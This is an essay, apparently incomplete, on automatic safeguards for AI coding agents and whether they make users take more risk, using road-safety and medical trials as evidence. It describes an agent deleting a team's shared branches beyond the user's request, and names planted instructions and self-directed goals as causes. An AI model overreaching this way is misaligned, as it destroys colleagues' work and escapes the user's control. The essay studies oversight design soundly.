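# Background safeguards for AI agents and the complacency they may induce

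## What background safeguards are and how people may respond to them

A background safeguard is a tool that checks an AI agent's actions automatically and stays unnoticed unless it blocks an action or passes one to a person. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and sends requests over the network, one step after another, until it finishes a task or gives up. Coding agents such as Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, do this on a programmer's own computer, often with access to systems the programmer shares with colleagues. Both companies released background safeguards for their coding agents in 2026.

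The older arrangement is to ask a person before each step, which is slow, and people who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them. An automatic check avoids these problems, but it may also make people feel safer, which sometimes leads them to take more risk. A developer might give the agent jobs she used to do herself, or an employer might connect it to more of the company's systems. A small increase in risk leaves most of the safeguard's benefit intact, but a large enough increase cancels the benefit or makes the outcome worse than it would be without the safeguard.

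### Ways of limiting an agent

An agent's permissions are the things it may do without asking, such as running commands, deleting files or spending money. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what one agent did when a programmer asked it to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's version history. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, while others are on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a text pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them, although the programmer may have meant only the local ones.

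That is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, or it may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though the company said it did not currently see this in practice. The branch deletion probably came from overeagerness, but an honest mistake would look much the same from outside.

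With approval prompts, the agent asks before the deletion. Claude Code's prompt, as Anthropic documents it, shows the command and offers up to four options: approve it, approve it and don't ask again for commands like it, approve it and switch to automatic review, or reject it. A programmer who reads the command will notice that it refers to the server.

Choosing "don't ask again" creates an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt. How much it allows depends on its wording. In Git, the program that manages branches, a rule for `git log` commands covers only viewing the project's history, while a rule for every git command also covers deleting the team's branches. A rule that the programmer saves from a prompt stays in force in later sessions.

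A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, programs and networks that an agent can reach. If the sandbox has no network access, the agent's attempt to delete branches on the server fails, regardless of what it has concluded about the programmer's wishes. Sandboxes need upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability. A programmer who does want the server's old branches deleted has to open the boundary or make an exception.

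The background safeguards discussed here are forms of automatic review, in which a second model takes the person's place. Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions before they run, and Codex's Auto-review decides whether to approve requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic says auto mode would block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and nobody could undo the deletion. In bypass mode, the agent runs without approval prompts or an automatic check, except for a few extreme commands, so it would delete the branches. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage.

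People can combine most of these, and they can also widen permissions without changing a setting. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user can often clear a block by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. A programmer who writes "delete these six branches on the server" therefore permits something that "clean up old branches" does not, and no settings file records that permission.

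Every reviewer, human or automatic, stops some share of dangerous actions (its catch rate) and lets the rest through (its miss rate). A good safeguard lowers the miss rate. The resulting harm also depends on exposure, which is how many risky actions the agent gets the chance to take and how much damage each could do. Giving the agent wider permissions increases this exposure.

### What "invisible" can mean

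People call safeguards of this kind invisible, but the word covers three situations that ought to have different effects on behaviour.

A safeguard is *hidden* if the person does not know that it exists. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer describes finding an unfamiliar model name in their company's usage dashboard, with far more activity than the models the company had selected. The customer asks what it does and whether anyone can turn it off. A safeguard is *silent* if the person knows that it is on but never notices it working, and *intermittent* if the person sees it only when it blocks something.

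Safeguards for coding agents usually run silently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August, and Anthropic has since extended the default to its other plans. Many users therefore have the safeguard without having chosen it, although they are told about it. The terminal version shows a notice the first time and an "auto mode on" label in the status bar from then on. When the reviewer approves an action, the action simply runs. When it blocks one, the user gets a notification, and repeated blocks bring back the approval prompts.

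Blocks are rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, where no review applies. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The proportions vary with the task and the sandbox settings, but a user who is interrupted three times in 10,000 actions will see no sign of the safeguard for most of the working day. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial.

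The distinction matters because people respond to perceived protection, which is how protected they believe they are, regardless of what the tool actually does. Vrolix's (2006) review of the road-safety literature, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes a model by Klebelsberg that separates objective safety from subjective safety, or how safe people feel. In this model, roads become safer when objective safety rises more than subjective safety, and more dangerous when subjective safety rises more.

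A hidden safeguard should do well on this model, and road research supports that. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) found no case in which road users responded measurably to a safety change that was invisible to them. Those changes were hidden ones, such as beams inside car doors that most drivers had never heard of. Background safeguards also work out of sight, but a user who reads "auto mode on" all day has a visible reminder of them, so the finding doesn't show that she won't respond.

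Not knowing about a safeguard may not fully prevent complacency. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had participants wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. They presented the helmet only as a mount, and it could not have made the laboratory tasks safer, but participants who wore it scored higher on risk taking. However, a helmet is a familiar object that wearers can feel on their heads, so the result provides little evidence about how people respond to software they have never heard of.

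Users can't watch a silent safeguard work, so their sense of protection has to come from its label, the vendor's claims, or a run of sessions in which nothing went wrong. An uneventful session is weak evidence that the safeguard works, because the agent may have attempted nothing dangerous, or the reviewer may have let through a deletion that nobody will discover until a colleague looks for the branch. A visible block is more informative, but it could make people either more or less cautious. One programmer may take it as proof that the safeguard works and relax, while another may become more wary because she has learned that her agent tries to delete other people's branches.

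Whether a safeguard is invisible also depends on the person. An employer who turns on automatic review for the whole company knows about it even if half the developers dismissed the notice, and may be the one who then connects the agent to the production database.

### Risk compensation, complacency and habituation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described it as the hypothesis that people "use up" the additional safety. In the branch example, a programmer who had always deleted the server's branches herself now delegates that job to the agent and gives it the password it needs.

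*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, gives a stricter definition of risk compensation. Two behaviours must have opposite effects on the chance of some bad event, and the one that lowers the chance must cause the one that raises it. A programmer who uses auto mode and also grants broad permissions is therefore not necessarily compensating, because she may have granted them long before, or for convenience rather than because she felt protected. The study also distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis, the much stronger psychological theory that people try to keep their perceived risk at a preferred level. Someone can offset a fifth of a safety gain by taking more risk without aiming for any such level.

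Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants. Here the programmer delegates the same work with the same permissions as before, but she no longer looks through the list of deleted branches afterwards. Whether that is complacent depends on how often the agent deletes the wrong branch and how easily the team can restore it. If the agent almost never makes this mistake and the team can fix it in a minute, skipping the check may be a sensible use of her time.

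*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People deliberately run agents in these conditions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, one drawback of the old prompts was that a user could not start a large task and walk away.

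Habituation means responding less to a warning or prompt as it recurs. The programmer who answers prompts by hand reads the first few deletion commands closely, but by the thirtieth she presses "yes" without noticing that this one names the server. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers refused about 17% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this decline, but so could tiredness or a wish to finish the session.

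A background safeguard is likely to weaken some of these responses and strengthen others. It removes most prompts, which should reduce habituation and may leave people more alert to the prompts that remain. But the prompts also regularly made the programmer look at what the agent was doing, so with fewer of them she may become more complacent. Whether she delegates more is a separate question, and a fall in careless approvals would not answer it.

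### Evans's formula

Evans expressed the combined effect of such responses in one line:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The expected change is the benefit a safeguard would bring if people kept behaving exactly as before. The feedback parameter f measures how much their changed behaviour adds to or subtracts from that benefit.

Suppose a company's agents would, in a year, delete 100 branches that somebody still needed. Engineers calculate that a safeguard would stop 80 of those deletions if nobody changed their habits, so they expect an 80% reduction.

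| f | Actual change | Needed branches lost | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% fewer | 12 | People became more careful, which added to the benefit |
| 0 | 80% fewer | 20 | The safeguard worked as the engineers expected |
| −0.5 | 40% fewer | 60 | Changed behaviour used up half the benefit |
| −1 | None | 100 | Changed behaviour used up all of it |
| −1.5 | 40% more | 140 | The company is worse off than without the safeguard |

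The row for −0.5 could result if people handed over so much more work that the agents attempted 300 bad deletions instead of 100, while the safeguard still stopped four in five. f can also be positive, because a safeguard can remind people of the danger. Evans suggested that fastening a seat belt might do this for drivers. An occasional blocked deletion might likewise remind programmers. In this example f cannot exceed 0.25, the value at which no needed branch is lost, but there is no similar limit on the losses.

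The formula gives the size of a response but not its cause. If the company's f is −0.5 at the end of the year, bolder delegation, less careful checking, or both could be the cause. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because he thought it assumed an explanation before anyone had evidence for one, and he preferred "human behavior feedback". The term is still useful where there is evidence that people took the extra risk because they felt protected. Evans also held that f can be found only by measuring it after a change takes effect, usually with great difficulty.

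### Wider than what?

The change to expect from a background safeguard depends on how a person worked with agents before. Suppose three programmers switch to auto mode and ask for the same branch clean-up. The first used bypass mode, so the switch adds a check where she had none. The second had an allow rule for every shell command. Auto mode suspends rules that broad, so her agent also has less freedom than before. The third read every prompt carefully, and has now replaced her own judgement with a classifier that will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic draws the same contrast about its reviewer's miss rate, which it calls a substantial improvement on bypass mode and arguably a step back from careful manual approval.

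Permissions count as wider here only if they are wider than the same person would have set without the safeguard. What an ideally careful reviewer would have allowed is irrelevant. What the person allowed last year is largely irrelevant too, because agents have improved, people have grown used to them, and she might have loosened her settings anyway. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute those changes to the safeguard.

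Automatic review changes, by design, which actions run without a person's approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate for the sandbox, since its limits don't change. But in the breakdown from Trębacz and colleagues, 713 actions that would each have interrupted the user went ahead without doing so. This is part of the expected change, in which the automatic reviewer's miss rate replaces the person's. The behavioural response is whatever further access or work people then give the agent, such as a looser boundary, another password, or a request to clean up old branches in every project the company owns.

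## Predicting whether people will take more risk: evidence from road safety

A company about to release a background safeguard cannot measure f yet, so it has to estimate people's response from comparable cases, and road safety has many. Since the 1960s, governments and carmakers have introduced seat belts, brakes and road markings that should have prevented a predictable share of deaths. Researchers have since studied how the number of deaths changed and, less often, how people's driving changed.

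### Whether drivers cancel the whole benefit

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that such rules made accidents less harmful to drivers and so prompted them to take more risk. He reasoned that drivers want to be safe but also want to arrive early or enjoy the speed, and accept some extra danger to do so. Because a safer car makes speed less dangerous, they drive faster and lose part of the added protection. This reasoning alone doesn't establish how large that part is.

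Peltzman's data suggested that riskier driving offset nearly all of the benefit of car safety rules. According to Vrolix, he used accident rates from before the rules to project later ones, allowing for factors such as income, alcohol and the share of young drivers. He then compared the projection with the actual figures and found that the rules had not lowered the highway death rate, and that some of the deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that his research assistant had looked for the benefit of the rules and couldn't find any. The result depends heavily on the projection. If it underestimated how many people would have died without the rules, the comparison would miss a real benefit even if nobody had driven differently.

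Other economists repeated the analysis and got smaller offsets. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, added more years of data and more information about cars and roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, again found a considerable offset, though their estimate was imprecise. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed this literature and noted that most tests had found offsetting behaviour but had relied on aggregate data, such as totals for a country or state, which can't show what any particular driver did.

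The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman and argued that the offset is complete in the long run. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive returns to their target level. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat. A disturbance changes a house's temperature temporarily, but only a new setting changes it permanently. On this view, safer roads and cars are disturbances, and only measures that make people want less risk have a lasting effect.

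Wilde's best-known example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply because drivers thought the roads had become dangerous and took more care, but accident rates returned to their earlier levels within about a year. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but it doesn't show that they have a target level of risk. Drivers would have relaxed in the same way if they had just got used to the new side of the road.

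The target is hard to test because nobody can measure it. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, summarises an objection by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik that if accidents stay level, this is counted as a success for the theory, and if they fall, the target is said to have changed. Where the theory makes a definite prediction, the data go against it. Evans reported in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* that deaths per mile travelled in the United States were over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. Wilde's claim concerned risk per hour on the road rather than per mile, but Evans argued that no reasonable conversion could bring a difference that large close to zero.

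Designers therefore need not assume that users will cancel out all the protection a safeguard provides. Wilde's choice of unit still matters, though, because a safeguard that halves the harm per action may not lower a company's harm per year.

### Seat belts

Pedestrian and cyclist deaths can distinguish drivers taking more risk from seat belts working less well than engineers hoped. A driver's belt doesn't protect people outside the car, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as more drivers wear them.

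Britain seemed to show this pattern after seat belts became compulsory in 1983. Vrolix reports that Harvey and Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They were rightly cautious about the cause, because comparing one country before and after one law can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had better data. US states adopted belt laws at different times between 1984 and 1997, and the study used surveys of how many people in each state actually wore belts. It also addressed a problem that earlier work had missed. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. Cohen and Einav therefore used the laws to isolate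 changes in belt use that road danger had not caused. They could reproduce some of the older findings of compensation without this correction, but with it they found that belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

A small effect could still have gone undetected, because only about 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 yearly deaths were outside cars. The benefit to occupants has held up well. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the original estimates and added 22 years of data. The updated figures link the stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications.

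When a safety measure saves fewer lives than forecast, the reason may not be that people compensated by taking more risk. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the 5,536 the federal government expected, yet they found no significant sign that belt use led to careless driving.

Some drivers probably do take more risk when they wear a seat belt. In a Dutch experiment by Wiel Janssen on a 105-kilometre motorway route, people who didn't normally wear belts drove faster when they had to wear one, and those who kept wearing belts were later more likely to follow other cars closely. Evans used the crash data and other studies of driving to estimate that f for belt laws is between −0.1 and 0.2. By this estimate, the typical response is small and may even improve safety, although particular groups can respond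 differently.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner on a slippery road. One analysis of German crash records predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. The best experiment in this literature took place at a Munich taxi company that ran cars of the same make with and without anti-lock brakes.

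Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, so cautious or reckless drivers could not choose the better brakes themselves. The study collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observed driving in 1985 and 1986. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns, kept less accurately to their lanes and more often forced someone to take sudden action to avoid a collision. The mechanisms the study identified included inattention from feeling safer and overestimating the brakes in certain conditions.

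In Munich, f was about −1 if we count only the number of accidents. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), read the trial more favourably, because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. Weighted by harm, the brakes probably still helped, though by less than expected. The same trial can therefore give different values of f, depending on whether we count accidents or harm. Similarly, two companies could disagree about a safeguard if one counts wrongly deleted branches and the other counts the hours its staff spend restoring them.

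Taxi drivers are also unusual because they know their cars well and, as Damn Interesting's *The Balance of Risk* points out, have good reason to drive faster, unlike someone out to see the scenery. A later study in Norway found a similar response among taxi drivers. For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. The study did not assign the brakes at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the drivers.

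Crash data from ordinary drivers were mixed. Evans compared the 1991 and 1992 versions of seven General Motors models, on which anti-lock brakes became standard in 1992. The ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was 10% lower for the cars with anti-lock brakes. These cars were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on a wet road, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Their ratio of rollovers to other crashes was 39% higher. Other researchers found that more cars with anti-lock brakes left the road, and an Australian analysis that Vrolix cites found that the increases and decreases in crashes cancelled out.

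Compensation can explain only some of this. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, and that driver may have ordinary brakes. A driver who can steer while braking hard may steer off the road. An analysis of fatal crashes, also in Vrolix, found that cars with anti-lock brakes killed fewer pedestrians and people in other vehicles but more of their own occupants, the reverse of Peltzman's finding. Crash counts show which accidents became more common, but researchers needed observers and cameras to show that drivers had changed how they drove.

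Aids that act on the driver's behalf raise the same concern. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to hold a set distance from the car ahead. In a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, people using it drove faster and came closer to the car in front. Automatic braking is more like a background safeguard, since it does nothing until a collision threatens. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans recalled that he had never come closer to a rear-end collision than as a passenger in a demonstration of an early, experimental radar brake.

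### Partial offsets and a possible perverse effect

Some measures fall between seat belts and the Munich taxis because drivers offset only part of the safety benefit by taking more risk. In the 1970s, Kåre Rumar and colleagues secretly measured the speed of Swedish cars on a curve. Drivers with studded winter tyres went faster than those without, but the extra grip more than offset the extra speed, so they kept a larger margin against skidding. Evans and a colleague, Robert Herman, measured this kind of trade-off by varying how quickly a car could accelerate and asking drivers to cross in front of an approaching vehicle at the last moment they thought acceptable. Faster acceleration gave the drivers 0.50 seconds of extra margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps.

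Marked pedestrian crossings are the usual example of a measure that makes people less safe. Herms compared 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings in San Diego over five years. Cars hit 177 pedestrians on the marked crossings and 31 on the unmarked ones. Even after allowing for the greater number of people using marked crossings, a pedestrian there was about twice as likely to be hit. Evans concluded that the markings gave pedestrians a sense of security without making drivers more careful.

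Later studies narrowed the finding. Vrolix reports that Zegeer and colleagues matched 1,000 marked crossings with 1,000 unmarked ones in 30 US cities. On two-lane roads, the markings made no significant difference. On wider roads with more than 10,000 vehicles a day, marked crossings had more crashes per pedestrian, and the gap grew with traffic. In a typical crash there, one driver stopped and a second, in the next lane, did not. The pedestrian may have taken the first car's stopping to mean that the way was clear. A separate study of older pedestrians found that, where there were no signals or stop signs, the risk at marked crossings was three times that at unmarked ones. It found no difference where there were signals or stop signs.

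These counts don't show what the pedestrians were thinking, and a city may paint crossings in places that are more dangerous in ways the researchers couldn't control for. But if Evans's explanation is right, the harm came from a measure that was easy to notice and offered little protection of its own. The equivalent safeguard for agents would be a prominently labeled reviewer that catches few problems.

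### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund tried to predict which measures people will compensate for. He proposed four conditions, which Vrolix sets out together with his rules of thumb. People are unlikely to compensate for a measure if they don't easily notice it (visibility), if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally (effect), if they don't want to behave differently (motivation), or if someone else tightly controls what they do (control).

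The side-guard beams inside car doors do not meet the first condition. Evans did not measure f for them, but he reasoned that it must be very close to zero because too few drivers read about them in the news to change the total much. The table compares the beams with anti-lock brakes and a background safeguard such as Claude Code's auto mode.

| Condition | Side-guard beams | Anti-lock brakes | Background safeguard |
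|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Most drivers don't know they exist | The driver feels them under hard braking | It blocks few actions, but the label and the missing prompts are easy to notice |
| Effect | Driving feels the same | The car stops and steers better | The agent works on without waiting for the user |
| Motivation | The beams give no new reason to drive differently | Strong for a taxi driver in a hurry | Strong for users who want to hand over long tasks |
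| Control | Drivers have wide latitude | Drivers have wide latitude | Depends on whether an employer fixes the agent's permissions |

The four conditions are more useful for ruling out compensation than for predicting its size. Seat belts seem to meet all four. Drivers can see and feel them, many drivers would like to go faster, and the police can't watch everyone. Yet the response to belt laws was close to zero. A distinction in Elvik's list of factors, also in Vrolix, may explain this. He expects more adaptation to measures that make a crash less likely, such as better brakes, than to those that make it less harmful, such as airbags. Drivers can feel the effect of better brakes in ordinary driving but get no feedback from an airbag until they crash.

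Racing drivers don't fit this distinction neatly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. It estimated a stronger response from drivers when it considered only changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. People with an unusually strong motive to go faster may therefore use any kind of protection to do so.

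### What to expect from a background safeguard

Only a hidden safeguard resembles the beams inside a car door. Users of a publicised one may seldom see it block anything, but they notice at once that the agent has stopped asking for permission. This is direct feedback, closer to the grip of a studded tyre, except that users learn from it only that the agent is faster, not whether it is safer.

Elvik's distinction supports the same conclusion. A reviewer that stops a bad deletion makes the accident less likely, as brakes do, while a backup from which the team can restore the branch makes it less harmful, as an airbag does. The road evidence suggests that people would respond more to the reviewer than to the backup. Seat belts, like backups, reduce harm, so the small response to them is less reassuring about automatic review than it first appears.

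Users' motivation to take more risk will vary a good deal. A programmer with a long list of tedious jobs resembles the Munich taxi driver, because she benefits immediately from handing over more work. She may also suffer less from a mistake than he does, since the agent could delete a colleague's branch rather than her own. Someone who uses an agent for an occasional small edit gains little from wider permissions and probably won't grant them.

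Control is the condition an employer can influence most. If the company sets which systems an agent can reach, a developer who feels safer cannot connect it to the production database. She can still give it more jobs within those limits, or word her requests to authorise more. The people who set the limits have the most control, and they are also the most likely to have read the vendor's claims about the safeguard.

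This evidence suggests that f is negative for developers who delegate heavily and set their own permissions, and closer to zero where an employer sets the permissions. The road studies don't support a more exact estimate, because most of them concern people who drive every day and risk their own bodies, and the size of the response varied widely even among those drivers.

The road evidence also suggests a reason people might grant agents wider permissions that has little to do with feeling safe. Evans argued that a likely small penalty influences drivers more than a remote chance of death, so the prospect of a $20 fine slows them more than the danger does. Approval prompts may have worked like such a fine. Each additional job a programmer gave her agent brought more interruptions, which discouraged her from delegating too much, whatever she thought of the danger. Automatic review removes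 most of those interruptions, so she might delegate more even if she believed the reviewer caught nothing.

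## Separating the effect of feeling protected from that of being protected

Comparing developers who use a safeguard with developers who don't can't reliably show how the safeguard changes behaviour, because developers who already wanted to hand over risky work also have the most reason to switch it on. If the users have connected their agents to twice as many company systems, for example, risk compensation may not be the reason. Surveys of antivirus users have the same weakness, because an infection may have led someone to install the software.

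Assigning the safeguard at random, as the Munich study did with brakes, removes this problem, but developers who get the safeguard still differ from the rest in three ways: the reviewer stops some of their agents' mistakes, the developers know it is there, and their agents interrupt them less. If these developers then connect more systems, researchers can't tell from the comparison which difference was responsible.

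### The two-by-two design

Researchers who study caffeine, nicotine and alcohol use the balanced placebo design to separate a drug's effects from the effects of people's expectations. As *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* describes it, half the participants get the drug and half get a placebo. The researchers tell half of each group the truth about which they received and mislead the other half.

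The same design would work for a background safeguard. Researchers would switch the reviewer on for half the developers and off for the other half, and within each half they would tell some developers it is on and others it is off. The table shows invented results for the average number of company systems that developers in each group had connected to their agents by the end of such a trial.

| | Reviewer on | Reviewer off |
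|---|---|---|
| Told it is on | 7 | 6 |
| Told it is off | 4 | 4 |

Developers who have no reviewer, and know it, connect four systems, which is the baseline. Developers who have a reviewer but don't know it also connect four, so in this example protection alone doesn't change the number. If they had connected more, the cause would have to be something they noticed while working, such as having fewer accidents to clean up.

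The developers who believe the inactive reviewer is working connect six systems instead of four. Belief alone accounts for the two extra systems, since the reviewer has done nothing that could have influenced the developers. The agents can now reach 50% more systems and nothing stops their mistakes, so the extra access only adds risk. If this group had stayed at four, the company could conclude that its label and announcement were harmless and look elsewhere for the cause of any increase in access.

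In ordinary use, where the reviewer is on and developers know it, they connect seven systems, three more than the baseline group. Comparing only these two groups would not explain the difference. With the full design, we can attribute two of the extra systems to developers' belief that the reviewer is on, and the third to the combination of that belief and a working reviewer. Perhaps seeing an action blocked reassures only developers who know there is a reviewer.

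All four groups must see the same approval prompts. Otherwise the developers with a reviewer might connect more systems simply because delegating was less tedious. Turning the prompts off for everyone is easiest, but the two groups without a reviewer would then run in bypass mode, which is dangerous outside an isolated environment.

### Sunscreen

*Randomized controlled trial testing the impact of high-protection sunscreens on sun-exposure behavior* (2005) comes closest to a complete version of this design. Researchers offered free sunscreen to 367 people on one-week holidays at four French resorts. One group received a cream with a sun protection factor (SPF) of 40 labelled "high protection", another received the same cream labelled "basic protection", and a third received an SPF 12 cream also labelled "basic protection". The researchers left out the fourth combination, a weak cream labelled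 as strong, for ethical reasons.

The label made no difference to how long people sunbathed, how often they burned or how much cream they used. People given the stronger cream did not sunbathe longer either (12.9 hours a week, against 14.6 with the weaker one), and fewer of them got sunburnt (14%, against 24%). However, everyone knew they had some protection, so the trial compared the effects of more and less perceived protection and did not test the effect of perceiving none.

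An earlier trial found that protection can change behaviour even when people don't know how much of it they have. For *Sunscreen use and duration of sun exposure* (1999), researchers gave 87 French and Swiss people aged 18 to 24 either SPF 10 or SPF 30 sunscreen for their summer holidays, without the participants or medical staff knowing who had which. The SPF 30 group spent 72.6 hours in the sun, compared with 58.2 for the SPF 10 group, and the two groups burned equally often. If we count only sunburn, f was about −1.

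The researchers had suspected that sunscreen prolongs exposure by delaying sunburn. Someone who stays on the beach until her skin starts to sting will stay longer with a better sunscreen, whatever the label says. Similarly, a programmer may keep giving an agent more work until something goes wrong. A good safeguard would postpone that moment, so even a hidden one could lead the programmer to delegate more.

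### HIV prevention pills

A daily pill can protect people against HIV, and when researchers began testing it, many worried that people taking it would stop using condoms. The iPrEx trial enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries between 2007 and 2009. Participants were randomly assigned the drug or a placebo and weren't told which they had. The drug reduced infections by 44%.

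*Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) points out that comparing the two arms of such a trial can't reveal risk compensation, because participants don't know which pill they are taking. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared participants by which pill they believed they were taking. After 12 weeks, 553 thought they were taking the drug, 223 thought they were taking the placebo and 1,429 said they didn't know. The guesses bore little relation to which pill people were actually taking, so the trial included people in all four cells of the two-by-two design.

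Those who believed they had the drug did not take more risk. Among participants who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial, those who believed they had the drug were about as likely to report it later as those who believed they had the placebo (ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). They were also no more likely to become careful again after they stopped taking the pills. People tend to understate their risky behaviour, so Marcus and colleagues also checked infections. Syphilis was no more common in one group than in the other.

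The iPrEx participants who were given the placebo but thought they had the drug are comparable to developers who think an inactive reviewer is working. Their rate of HIV infection was 0.8 times that of participants who correctly thought they had the placebo. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 1.8, so the false belief could have more than halved the risk or nearly doubled it.

The trial also shows that this kind of comparison can easily mislead. Participants who later guessed that they were on the drug averaged 12.8 receptive partners in the three months before the trial, compared with 7.7 for those who guessed placebo. A researcher who looked only at behaviour during the trial might have attributed the difference between the groups to the pills. Marcus and colleagues suggested that the behaviour may have led to the belief, because believing they had the drug eased people's worries about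 risks they were already taking.

The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers randomly assigned the pills but not participants' beliefs about them. Participants also received monthly counselling about risk, and, as Dunn and Glidden noted, nobody yet knew how well the drug worked. Someone who thinks she is probably taking a drug that might work has little reason to change her habits.

The PROUD trial removed that uncertainty. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, randomly assigned 544 men at 13 English clinics to start the pills at once or after a year. Everyone knew which group they were in. Three men in the immediate group became infected during the comparison, against 20 in the deferred group, an 86% lower rate. The result was so clear that the steering committee had the pills offered to the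 men still waiting.

Men in the immediate group showed some sign of riskier behaviour. After a year, 21% of them reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous 90 days, compared with 12% in the deferred group. However, the total number of partners did not differ significantly, and only 406 men returned the questionnaire. More men in the immediate group also had a bacterial sexually transmitted infection (57%, against 50%), but clinics had tested them more often, and adjusting for this largely removed the difference.

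PROUD compared men who were protected and knew it with men who weren't protected and knew they weren't. It therefore measured the net result, which matters most to a health service, but it can't show how much of any change in behaviour came from belief. It does suggest that belief can help, since the pills did better in PROUD than in iPrEx, perhaps partly because people are less inclined to take a tablet every day if it might be a placebo. Similarly, a developer who trusts her reviewer may leave it on when she would otherwise have switched to bypass mode.

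Believing that a product works is also different from feeling protected by it. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* reported no increase in unprotected sex, measured by traces of semen, among women taking HIV-prevention pills. Most of the women thought that someone on the pills had a low risk of HIV. But at some visits fewer than half said they had taken every pill in the past week, so they may not have felt protected themselves.

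### The bicycle helmet experiment

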